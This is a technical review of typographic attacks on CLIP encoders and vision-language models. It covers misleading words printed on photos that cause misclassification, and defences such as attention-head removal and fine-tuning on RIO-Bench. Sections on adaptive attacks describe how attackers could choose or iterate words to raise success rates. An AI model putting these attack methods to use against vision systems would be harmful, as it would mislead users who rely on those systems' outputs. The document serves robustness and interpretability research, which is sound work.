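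6. Test the finished system on its own kind of photo in three versions: without added text, with a wrong word and with the right word. Report accuracy for each class, and add a word-recognition test such as IIIT5K if reading matters at all.

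## Using the edited encoder in larger models and on unfamiliar text

Most chat models that accept pictures combine an image encoder, a small adapter network and a language model into a system called a vision-language model. The encoder turns the picture into patch tokens, the adapter converts these into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) examined how written words mislead two early vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and newer models still make the same kind of error.

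### How a word gets around the blocked heads

Dyslexify protects only the class token, whereas a vision-language model usually works from the patch tokens. Suppose a user shows such a model an apple with a note reading "iPod" and asks what the object is. Even with Dyslexify in the encoder, the word can reach the answer:

1. The squares that show the note enter the encoder as patch tokens, which contain the pen strokes from the start.
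2. In each layer, the MLP processes these tokens and the attention heads copy information between them. The heads in the circuit do this as usual, because Dyslexify blocks only what they write to the class token.
3. The adapter passes the finished patch tokens to the language model.
4. The language model's own attention heads copy information from the note's tokens to the position where the answer begins.

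Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that text can reach models like LLaVA through the patch tokens. They say the same of IP-Adapter, which lets a picture guide an image generator.

Many of these encoders have no class token to redirect attention to, so Liu and colleagues and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. This blocks part of step 2, but each patch token keeps its own contents and whatever the MLPs and the remaining heads add. In CLIP, information about the word can reach the class token only through attention heads, so removing the right ones blocks it. In a vision-language model, the language model can still read the word directly from the patch tokens, so removing heads should help much less.

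The text attribution score also needs a new target, since for CLIP it measures what a head writes to the class token. The July 2026 paper uses the first visual token, from the top-left corner of the picture, because vision transformers are known to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. The paper doesn't test whether the corner patch has this role. If the scoring pictures had text along a random edge, as they did for CLIP, the corner would lie inside the text strip about half the time.

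### RIO-Bench

Both papers test their edited models on RIO-Bench, the Read-or-Ignore Benchmark. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Read or Ignore?* to measure whether a model can ignore a misleading word when asked about an object and still read text when asked about it. They started from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the writing in them. Another collection, Open Images, has object labels for the same photographs, so they could add a question about objects to each scene.

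The object questions come in an open-ended form and a multiple-choice form with four options. For the attack, software prints one of the wrong options on the picture, away from any existing text. In the hard version, this word names a class close to the correct one in the Open Images class hierarchy, and in the medium and easy versions it names more distant classes. For the text questions, a language model writes a short, plausible but wrong phrase, and the software places it either near the text that answers the question or further away.

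The "clean" images in this benchmark are photographs with no added words. They still contain writing because they come from a collection about reading, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe the clean split as free of interference from text.

### Small gains in two model families out of three

Liu and colleagues trained new sparse dictionaries on the image encoders of Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, then chose heads separately for each encoder. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice object questions. The accuracies under attack and the gains (in percentage points) are averages over the easy, medium and hard versions, which have 3,166 questions each.

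| Model | Clean, intact | Attacked, intact | Gain, July 2026 paper | Gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 93.7% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | – | 63.0% | 1.0 | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 70.0% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7% | 65.0% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 92.0% | 46.2% | – | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 58.2% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
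| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0% | 53.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The agreement between the last two columns shows that two ways of choosing heads lead to similar results. It is not independent confirmation, because the same six researchers at the University of Virginia wrote both papers.

In the Gemma and Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested, removing heads barely reduced accuracy on clean pictures, but it recovered only 3% to 10% of the accuracy lost to misleading words. Dyslexify recovered 60% to 73% in CLIP models on ImageNet-100 with printed labels. The two tests differ in many ways, but a gap this large fits the idea that the language model gets the word directly from the patches.

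The gain for Gemma-3 12B is also unstable. Liu and colleagues later reran the 8B and 12B models and found differences of up to 0.8 points between runs, which they attribute to noise. In the second run, Gemma's gain fell from 2.4 points to 1.0 on the easy questions and from 1.4 to 0.3 on the hard ones. Qwen3-VL 8B kept an average gain of about 1.9 points, so its improvement is better established.

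In the second Gemma run, the team also removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Gemma-3 12B | Intact | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.76% | 94.63% | 94.31% |
| Easy | 50.69% | 51.67% | 51.83% |
| Medium | 48.61% | 49.65% | 49.62% |
| Hard | 46.65% | 46.90% | 46.02% |

On the easy and medium questions, removing random heads did as well as removing the selected ones. Removing the random heads may simply have weakened the encoder's output in a way that happened to help. The choice of heads mattered only on the hard questions, where it made a difference of 28 correct answers out of 3,166 (*p* = 0.03). This comparison used one random set, and another could have done better or worse, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that their selection beats random removal in vision-language models. They report no such control for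 Qwen, where it would be more informative because the gain is larger.

### Why InternVL did not improve

Liu and colleagues suggest that InternVL's adapter may explain why removing heads didn't improve the model. They also call the result consistent with InternVL's higher robustness before head removal, but this doesn't fit the table. InternVL3.5 8B loses 37 points to misleading words, while Qwen3-VL 8B loses only 25 and still benefits from head removal.

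The instability of the head selection in InternVL is a more useful clue. When the team trained the dictionaries twice, the same heads were chosen both times in InternVL's shallowest selected layer, but in the deepest one, only a quarter of the heads chosen in either run were chosen in both. For Gemma and Qwen, the two runs differed by at most one head on any version of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues interpret InternVL's instability as a sign that it has no localized circuit.

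InternVL has units that respond to lettering. For example, one latent in its dictionaries responds to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal. But removing the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three in any version. Heads can evidently respond to lettering without being necessary for the error, either because other heads carry the same information or because the patch tokens already contain enough of it.

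### Training the model to read or ignore

Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on 16,000 RIO-Bench training examples. They trained one version only on attacked object questions, so it could learn to ignore all text, and the other on a mixture of attacked object and attacked text questions. They also tried a prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* for getting the model to reason about the visual content first. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B on multiple-choice object questions.

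| Defence | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning prompt | 96.2% | 64.0% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.9% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Trained on both | 98.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training on both kinds of question nearly eliminated the object errors without harming reading. The same software produced the training and test attacks, so the 98.7% result probably overstates the protection against other kinds of text. Even so, the 26-point gain is far larger than any gain from head removal on this model. The prompt made this model worse. Across the six models, it helped four on attacked object questions but reduced accuracy on clean text questions in five.

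The team then checked which part of the model needed training. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuning only the language model raised attacked object accuracy from 65.9% to 98.5%, while fine-tuning only the image encoder lowered it to 62.3%. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the language model's reasoning mainly governs when to rely on text. The encoder result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other three scores are identical to those of the intact model, which suggests that the training hardly changed the encoder. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, training the encoder did have an effect, raising attacked object accuracy from 73.7% to 83.8% but lowering accuracy on clean text questions from 49.5% to 41.7%.

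In these models, the encoder receives the picture but not the question, so it produces the same tokens whether the user wants to identify a car or read its number plate. An encoder that removes the text will help identify the car but make the plate harder to read. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) avoids this by giving the encoder an instruction along with the picture. The same encoder can then represent either the object or the written word, and instructing it to ignore the text makes it more robust.

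RIO-Bench includes text questions to measure this trade-off, but neither paper on head removal reports results for them. The edited models' small accuracy losses on clean images were therefore measured only on questions about objects. It is unknown how much of their ability to read text Gemma and Qwen lose.

### New words and new lettering

A defence also has to work on text whose words, lettering or both differ from the text used to choose the heads. Hufe and colleagues' experiments on Food-101 and Aircraft mainly test new words, because they printed wrong labels on those photographs in the same way as on ImageNet-100.

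On Food-101, Dyslexify recovered roughly three-quarters of the lost accuracy in four models and half in ViT-g. On Aircraft it recovered much less:

| Aircraft | Attacked, intact | Attacked, edited | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.3% | 16.2% | 34% |
| ViT-L | 13.8% | 23.3% | 42% |
| ViT-H | 21.3% | 29.4% | 36% |
| ViT-g | 24.2% | 27.7% | 17% |
| ViT-bigG | 25.3% | 41.6% | 64% |

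Many aircraft names are strings such as "737-800", and the heads that carry digits may differ from those that carry ordinary words. Alternatively, a faint trace of the word may be enough to change the answer when the candidates look so similar. Printing aircraft names on photographs of food would help distinguish the two explanations.

The best available test for new lettering is SCAM, a set of photographs by Westerhoff and colleagues. It has about 1,160 photos, judging by the steps between its published percentages, so its results are much less noisy than those on PAINT. The object and background are the same in SCAM's handwritten, typed and covered versions, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the writing. The team tested both CLIP encoders and complete vision-language models, so researchers can use the same photos to measure how much protection remains when an encoder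 becomes part of a larger model.

One of the encoders they tested is a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. Without any editing, it chose the object over the written word in 98.71% of the photos with the writing covered, 69.16% of those with handwriting and 52.28% of those with typed text. The last figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of model, but none of the three papers on head removal reports results on SCAM, although Hufe and Purelku worked on both SCAM and Dyslexify.

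The evaluation by Liu and colleagues includes some handwriting, although they state that it does not. Two of their test sets, Disentangling and PAINT, consist of photographs with handwritten notes, and accuracy rose on both. However, most of these notes are easy to read, and the images used to score text attribution contain rendered text. Untidy handwriting remains untested, as do extreme warping and very low contrast, which Liu and colleagues also list as not covered.

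They also argue that the defence should work on new wordings and fonts, because scrambled glyphs produce nearly the same ranking of heads as real words. The ranking supports this only indirectly, since it shows that the score would select similar heads, not that removing them would keep a word in an unusual font from affecting the encoder. *QuISE* suggests a more direct test. It took 600 attacked pictures, changed either the appearance of the added text (for example by blurring or rotating it) or its content, and asked two vision-language models the same question about each version. Running an edited encoder on such pictures would show which changes make the defence fail.

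### Can anyone test an adaptive attack?

All the accuracies so far come from attacks prepared without considering the defence. Security researchers usually also test adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Hufe and colleagues recognize this as standard practice but argue that it is not feasible here, because typographic attacks are not differentiable and so cannot be optimized directly against Dyslexify.

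Words are discrete, so no gradient leads from one word to a slightly more misleading one, but an attacker can still optimize the text by trying several candidates and comparing the model's answers. Goh and colleagues found some of their attack words this way in 2021. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), the vision-language model generates the misleading text itself. Even a simple rule for choosing words can strengthen the attack. In RIO-Bench, replacing distantly related words with words closely related to the correct class lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 71.5% to 58.0%.

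The paper's note on misuse is hard to reconcile with the claim. It warns that attackers might craft inputs that increase the text heads' attention to the patches. Such inputs would not work against Dyslexify, which removes those heads' contribution, but the warning assumes that someone can optimize a picture with text for a chosen effect inside the model.

The omission matters because the success rate for one fixed word per photo clearly understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the word. With the heads chosen by random directions switched off, ViT-B/16 picked the written word in 12.6% of RTA-100 photos, compared with 30.8% for the intact model. As a rough estimate, if an attacker could try ten words on each photo and each succeeded independently at these rates, at least one would succeed on 74% of photos (1 − 0.874¹⁰) for the edited model and 97% for the intact one. The true figures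 would probably be lower, because some photos are easier to attack than others and the attempts would therefore not be independent.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They call their method a static defence against a static family of attacks, and say that attacks could plausibly get around it using text carried by the heads they did not select. A fair evaluation would try the same fixed number of candidate words on the intact and edited models, and report how often each model still gives the object's name with every word tried.

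## Judging how localized reading is

The claim that reading is localized in CLIP has at least four versions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Reading happens only in certain layers | Tests at every layer, on the patches that show the word as well as the class token |
| A few heads carry the word to the class token | Switching off these heads helps far more than switching off equally many others at similar depth |
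| Those heads do nothing else | Without them, the model performs as well as before on many tasks that don't involve text |
| The word has no other route | Without them, the model can't recognize words at all |

Existing experiments support the claim about a few heads best, and they contradict the claim that no other route exists.

### Where in the network reading happens

The probes that Hufe and colleagues trained on the class token show that the word arrives there in the second half of the network, but the network may have recognized it earlier. ViT-B/16 splits the image into patches 16 pixels wide, so a printed word usually covers several patches. The heads that write to the class token could combine the pieces, or heads and MLPs could assemble the word at the patches beforehand, possibly in early layers.

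Probes on the patch tokens would help distinguish these possibilities. Another test would use two copies of a photo, one with the word "pizza" and one with "shark", and swap the states of the patches containing the word at a chosen layer. If a swap at layer 4 changes the answer from "pizza" to "shark", most of the information about the word was still in those patches. If a swap at layer 9 changes nothing, the information had already passed to other tokens. None of the three papers on head removal reports such a test, so the claim about layers is well supported only for when information about the word reaches the class token.

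### Twenty random sets of heads

Removing almost any group of late heads might raise accuracy on attacked images. To check this, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads for each of their five models, matching the Clarity selection in number of heads and drawing from the same late layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on pictures with added words.

| Model | Random sets, mean | Standard deviation | Worst set | Best set | Clarity selection |
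|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −5.1 | 12.4 | −35.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | −0.8 | 12.7 | −45.3 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 7.9 | 7.0 | −14.1 | 16.5 | 23.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 4.8 | 9.5 | −19.5 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | −3.7 | 17.0 | −45.6 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

The Clarity selection beats all 20 random sets on all five models. A selection no better than random would come first out of 21 about 5% of the time on one model, and about 1 time in 4 million on all five if the models were independent. They aren't fully independent, since they share training data and test pictures, but chance is still a poor explanation for the result.

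On ViT-bigG, however, the selection beats the best random set by only 0.2 points. The 95% interval for the selection's gain runs from 11.6 to 14.1 points, so that random set may be just as good. Text attribution gained 18.0 points on the same model, a much clearer lead. But its selection may contain a different number of heads, in which case these random sets are not an exact control for it.

The team may also have tested the random sets and the selection on different pictures. The paper labels the random results "ImageNet-100-Text" and the selection's results "ImageNet-100-Text-D". Elsewhere, it gives a Clarity gain of 14.9 points for ViT-H on a held-out part of ImageNet-100-Text, which is less than the best random set's 16.5. If the team tested the random sets on that part, the selection doesn't beat every random set on ViT-H.

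Some random sets probably help because they include text heads by chance. The last six layers of ViT-H have 96 heads, and the random-direction method selects 15 of them. A random set of 15 would on average share two or three heads with that selection. The worst sets presumably include heads that the model needs to recognize objects.

Because of this spread, a single random set can mislead. On ViT-bigG, the selection would appear 58 points better than random if compared with the worst set, and no better if compared with the best. Even the average of 20 sets has a standard error of 3.8 points on this model. The Gemma-3 comparison used only one random set, so it could mislead in the same way.

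A stricter control would also take the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set does. Liu and colleagues drew their control heads from all the late layers together, so some sets may have done badly because they included too many heads from one important layer.

Hufe and colleagues report no random control for Dyslexify. Its greedy search keeps only heads whose removal helps, so a fair control would run the same search on a shuffled ranking. This would show how much of the result comes from the attention score rather than from trying heads until removing some helps.

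### How many heads carry the word

The selected circuits contain a small share of each model's heads, but for the threshold methods this is mostly because of the threshold. If scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off at one standard deviation selects about 16% of the heads, whether or not there is a distinct group of text heads. For the 96 late heads of ViT-H, that would be about 15, which is the number selected.

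Seeing how the result changes with the number of heads is more informative. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* gives results for three thresholds on ViT-H. The middle two columns are for RTA-100, and the last is for clean ImageNet-100 photos.

| Heads switched off | Object chosen | Written word chosen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
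| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Four heads, less than 1% of the model's 512, account for 57% of the gain from switching off 15 heads. This is good evidence that a few heads carry much of the information about the written word. Switching off nine more heads hardly reduces how often the model chooses the written word, so the remaining errors probably depend on heads with low scores or on components outside the late layers.

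The heads involved may also vary from picture to picture, as the "cauliflower" and "pot" examples from Liu and colleagues suggest. A circuit that works on average could therefore be a collection of smaller circuits, each important for some words or styles of lettering. Switching off one head at a time and recording which photos this corrects would show whether such variation is common. Liu and colleagues ran the single-head tests, but they report only how well each score predicts a head's average effect.

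### What else the text heads do

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe the latents of individual heads as overwhelmingly of one type, either text or objects. They are more cautious in their method, which selects only the extreme heads and leaves the intermediate ones unassigned. Their example latents also come from the extremes. The text attribution scores of the best lettering latents rise from 0.92 in ViT-B to 0.99 in ViT-bigG, but the larger model has more latents, so its highest score would tend to be higher anyway. These examples don't show what the other latents in the same heads represent.

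Liu and colleagues also compared the outputs of heads in the same layer using centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. The outputs became less alike in the last fifth of the network, so late heads are not interchangeable in general. Any one of them could still have several functions.

A small loss on clean photos doesn't rule out a second function either. Removing a head that carries information about objects may cause no measurable loss if another head supplies the same information. For ViT-bigG, removing the heads in the Clarity selection caused a loss of 3.3 points, so the selection evidently included heads that matter for more than text.

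The errors on attacked photos are harder to interpret. On RTA-100, the share of answers that were neither the object nor the written word rose by 2.5 to 5.8 points in all five models after the random-direction selection. The heads may also have carried information about objects. Another possible explanation is that the model would have misclassified some of these photos even without the written word, since the intact ViT-B misclassifies about a quarter of clean ImageNet-100 photos. RTA-100 can't separate these explanations because it has no text-free versions of its photos. SCAM has them and would be a better test.

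### Signs of other routes

After Dyslexify, CLIP can still recognize many cropped words, and written words still cause errors. With the random-direction selection switched off, the five models still classified 7.1% to 12.7% of the pictures made with an image-editing model as the added word. With 100 possible labels, chance would explain only about 1%. The edited models must therefore have another way to read the word in at least some pictures.

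The unstable selections on InternVL are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model has no localized circuit. The selections may also be unstable because many heads score close to the threshold, so retraining the dictionaries changes which ones pass it. This could happen if text were spread over many heads, or if the score were a poor measure for this encoder.

On an average picture, about 1.8 of InternVL's nine selected heads were active enough for their adaptive gate to switch off, yet the answers hardly changed. A stable selection, like the one for ViT-B, shows that the score is reproducible, but not that these heads are the only route for written-word information.

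### The head in layer 6 and the late heads

In ViT-B, the head that attends most strongly to lettering is in layer 6, while Liu and colleagues search only layers 10 and 11. The two approaches still give similar gains on RTA-100, 12.0 points with Dyslexify and 12.3 with text attribution. Both papers probably use the same model, since accuracy before the change is 56.3% in one and 56.4% in the other. Hufe and colleagues don't list the eight heads in their ViT-B circuit, so some of them may also be in Liu and colleagues' selection, and comparing the two lists would be the first step in checking this.

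If the lists differ, the heads may still belong to one path. The head in layer 6 could write to the class token a signal that lettering is present. This would change the class token's queries in layers 10 and 11, making the late heads attend to the word. Switching off either the early head or the late heads would then interrupt the same process. Alternatively, they could form separate paths. The early head might copy part of the word into the class token, where it remains until the end, while the late heads independently copy the word from the patches.

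An experiment could switch off the early group *E*, the late group *L*, and then both, leaving out any heads that the two lists share. If Δ is the gain in accuracy, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta(E\cup L) - \Delta(E) - \Delta(L)$$

The table shows three possible results, with invented gains in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Early group off | Late group off | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
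| One path, interrupted at two places | 12 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| Separate routes whose effects add up | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Either group can replace the other | 1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |

The published gains make full replacement unlikely, unless the two lists share most of their heads. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the other two arrangements. In the earlier example, "pizza" led "dog" by 0.02. If two separate routes each add 0.03 to the similarity with "pizza", switching off either one corrects the label, and switching off both doesn't improve accuracy further. The accuracy results therefore look like those of a single path, although the similarity to "pizza" falls twice as far when both routes are off. The experiment should also measure similarity to the written word.

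A more direct test would switch off the early group and check whether the late heads still attend to the lettering. If they stop, the test would then restore the late heads' outputs from the normal run while keeping the early group off. If the answer "pizza" returns, the early heads were acting mainly through the late ones. The reverse test is unnecessary because a head in layer 11 can't influence one in layer 6.

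None of the three papers reports switching off the two groups together, so similar gains from different layers don't yet show that CLIP has a single reading circuit.

### Compensation by later components

Switching off a head changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may partly make up for the loss. Most research on this effect concerns language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a model to compensate.

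*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens of text. It compares a head's direct contribution to a token's score with the drop in that score after the head is removed. If a head contributes 2.0 but the score falls by only 0.5, the remaining 1.5 is self-repair. Many late heads showed self-repair, but a small loss usually remained.

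Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer follows them. The final normalization can produce this effect by rescaling what remains after a head is removed. In CLIP, such rescaling should hardly change which label scores highest.

After some heads are removed, the remaining heads can compensate by suppressing the right answer less, as well as by taking over the removed heads' work. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model must complete with the right name. When the researchers removed the heads that copy the name, backup heads paid more attention to the name and copied it instead. Other heads, which normally lower the name's score, paid less attention to it and so lowered the score less. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

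Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism is the general explanation. They tested four language models on true and false statements and varied the signal in one or two important neurons. They describe the contribution of a later unit *r* to the answer as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 when the important neuron has its normal value, 0 when it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when it has its value for the opposite version. own<sub>r</sub> is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the neuron. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less when the signal weakens.

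Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values between them fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would produce a bend instead of a line. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

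In CLIP, a counterweight could work as follows, again with invented numbers. The text heads raise the similarity to "pizza" by 0.06, and a later MLP responds to the word by lowering it by 0.02. Switching off the heads removes both effects, so the similarity falls by only 0.04, even though no other component has started to read the word. The similarity could also fall by 0.04 if a backup head began to copy the word, but the word would then be read through a new route.

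An edited model that can still read written words has another route for doing so, but that route may have been weaker or inactive before the edit. The papers on head removal don't measure how much other components compensate for removed text heads.

One way to measure compensation would be to remove the heads' terms from the final sum only, then switch the same heads off during the run and compare the results. Compensation is a greater concern for the early heads in a Dyslexify circuit than for the late ones. In ViT-B, an MLP and five full layers follow the attention block of layer 6, while only one MLP follows the attention block of layer 11. Gradually increasing α, the class token's attention to itself in the selected heads, would also help. If the later components' contributions change in proportion to the heads' output, those components were probably responding to the word all along.

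### Patch tokens and word-responsive neurons

Removing a route to the class token does not erase information about the word from the patch tokens, so MLP neurons that respond to lettering in those tokens can remain active even when the typographic attack fails.

The Spider-Man neuron and the other word-responsive neurons that OpenAI described are in a ResNet, so they can't provide input to the text heads of a vision transformer. The ResNet results suggest a different kind of localization, with neurons more specific than heads. Bu and Gandelsman found that the images to which a neuron-head pair contributed most resembled the neuron's top images but not the head's. For example, the list of words that best describe head 21 starts with "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", but its pairing with neuron 624 responds to butterflies on clothing. There are relatively few heads for so many concepts, so each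 head has to handle several.

Some word-responsive neurons in a vision transformer might respond at the patches and provide the information that the text heads copy. Others might respond at the class token, after the heads have copied the information there. Switching off the text heads would help identify the second group, because those neurons should then respond less at the class token to pictures that contain a word.

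A researcher could use the second-order effects of Gandelsman and colleagues to measure the connection between neurons at the patches and the selected text heads. The formula for these effects is a sum over later heads, so it can show how much of a neuron's contribution to the written word passes through the text heads. If a neuron adds 0.010 to the similarity with "pizza" through those heads and 0.002 through all others, 83% of its contribution passes through the text heads. A low share would not rule out a connection, because the formula leaves out the neuron's influence on where the text heads attend.
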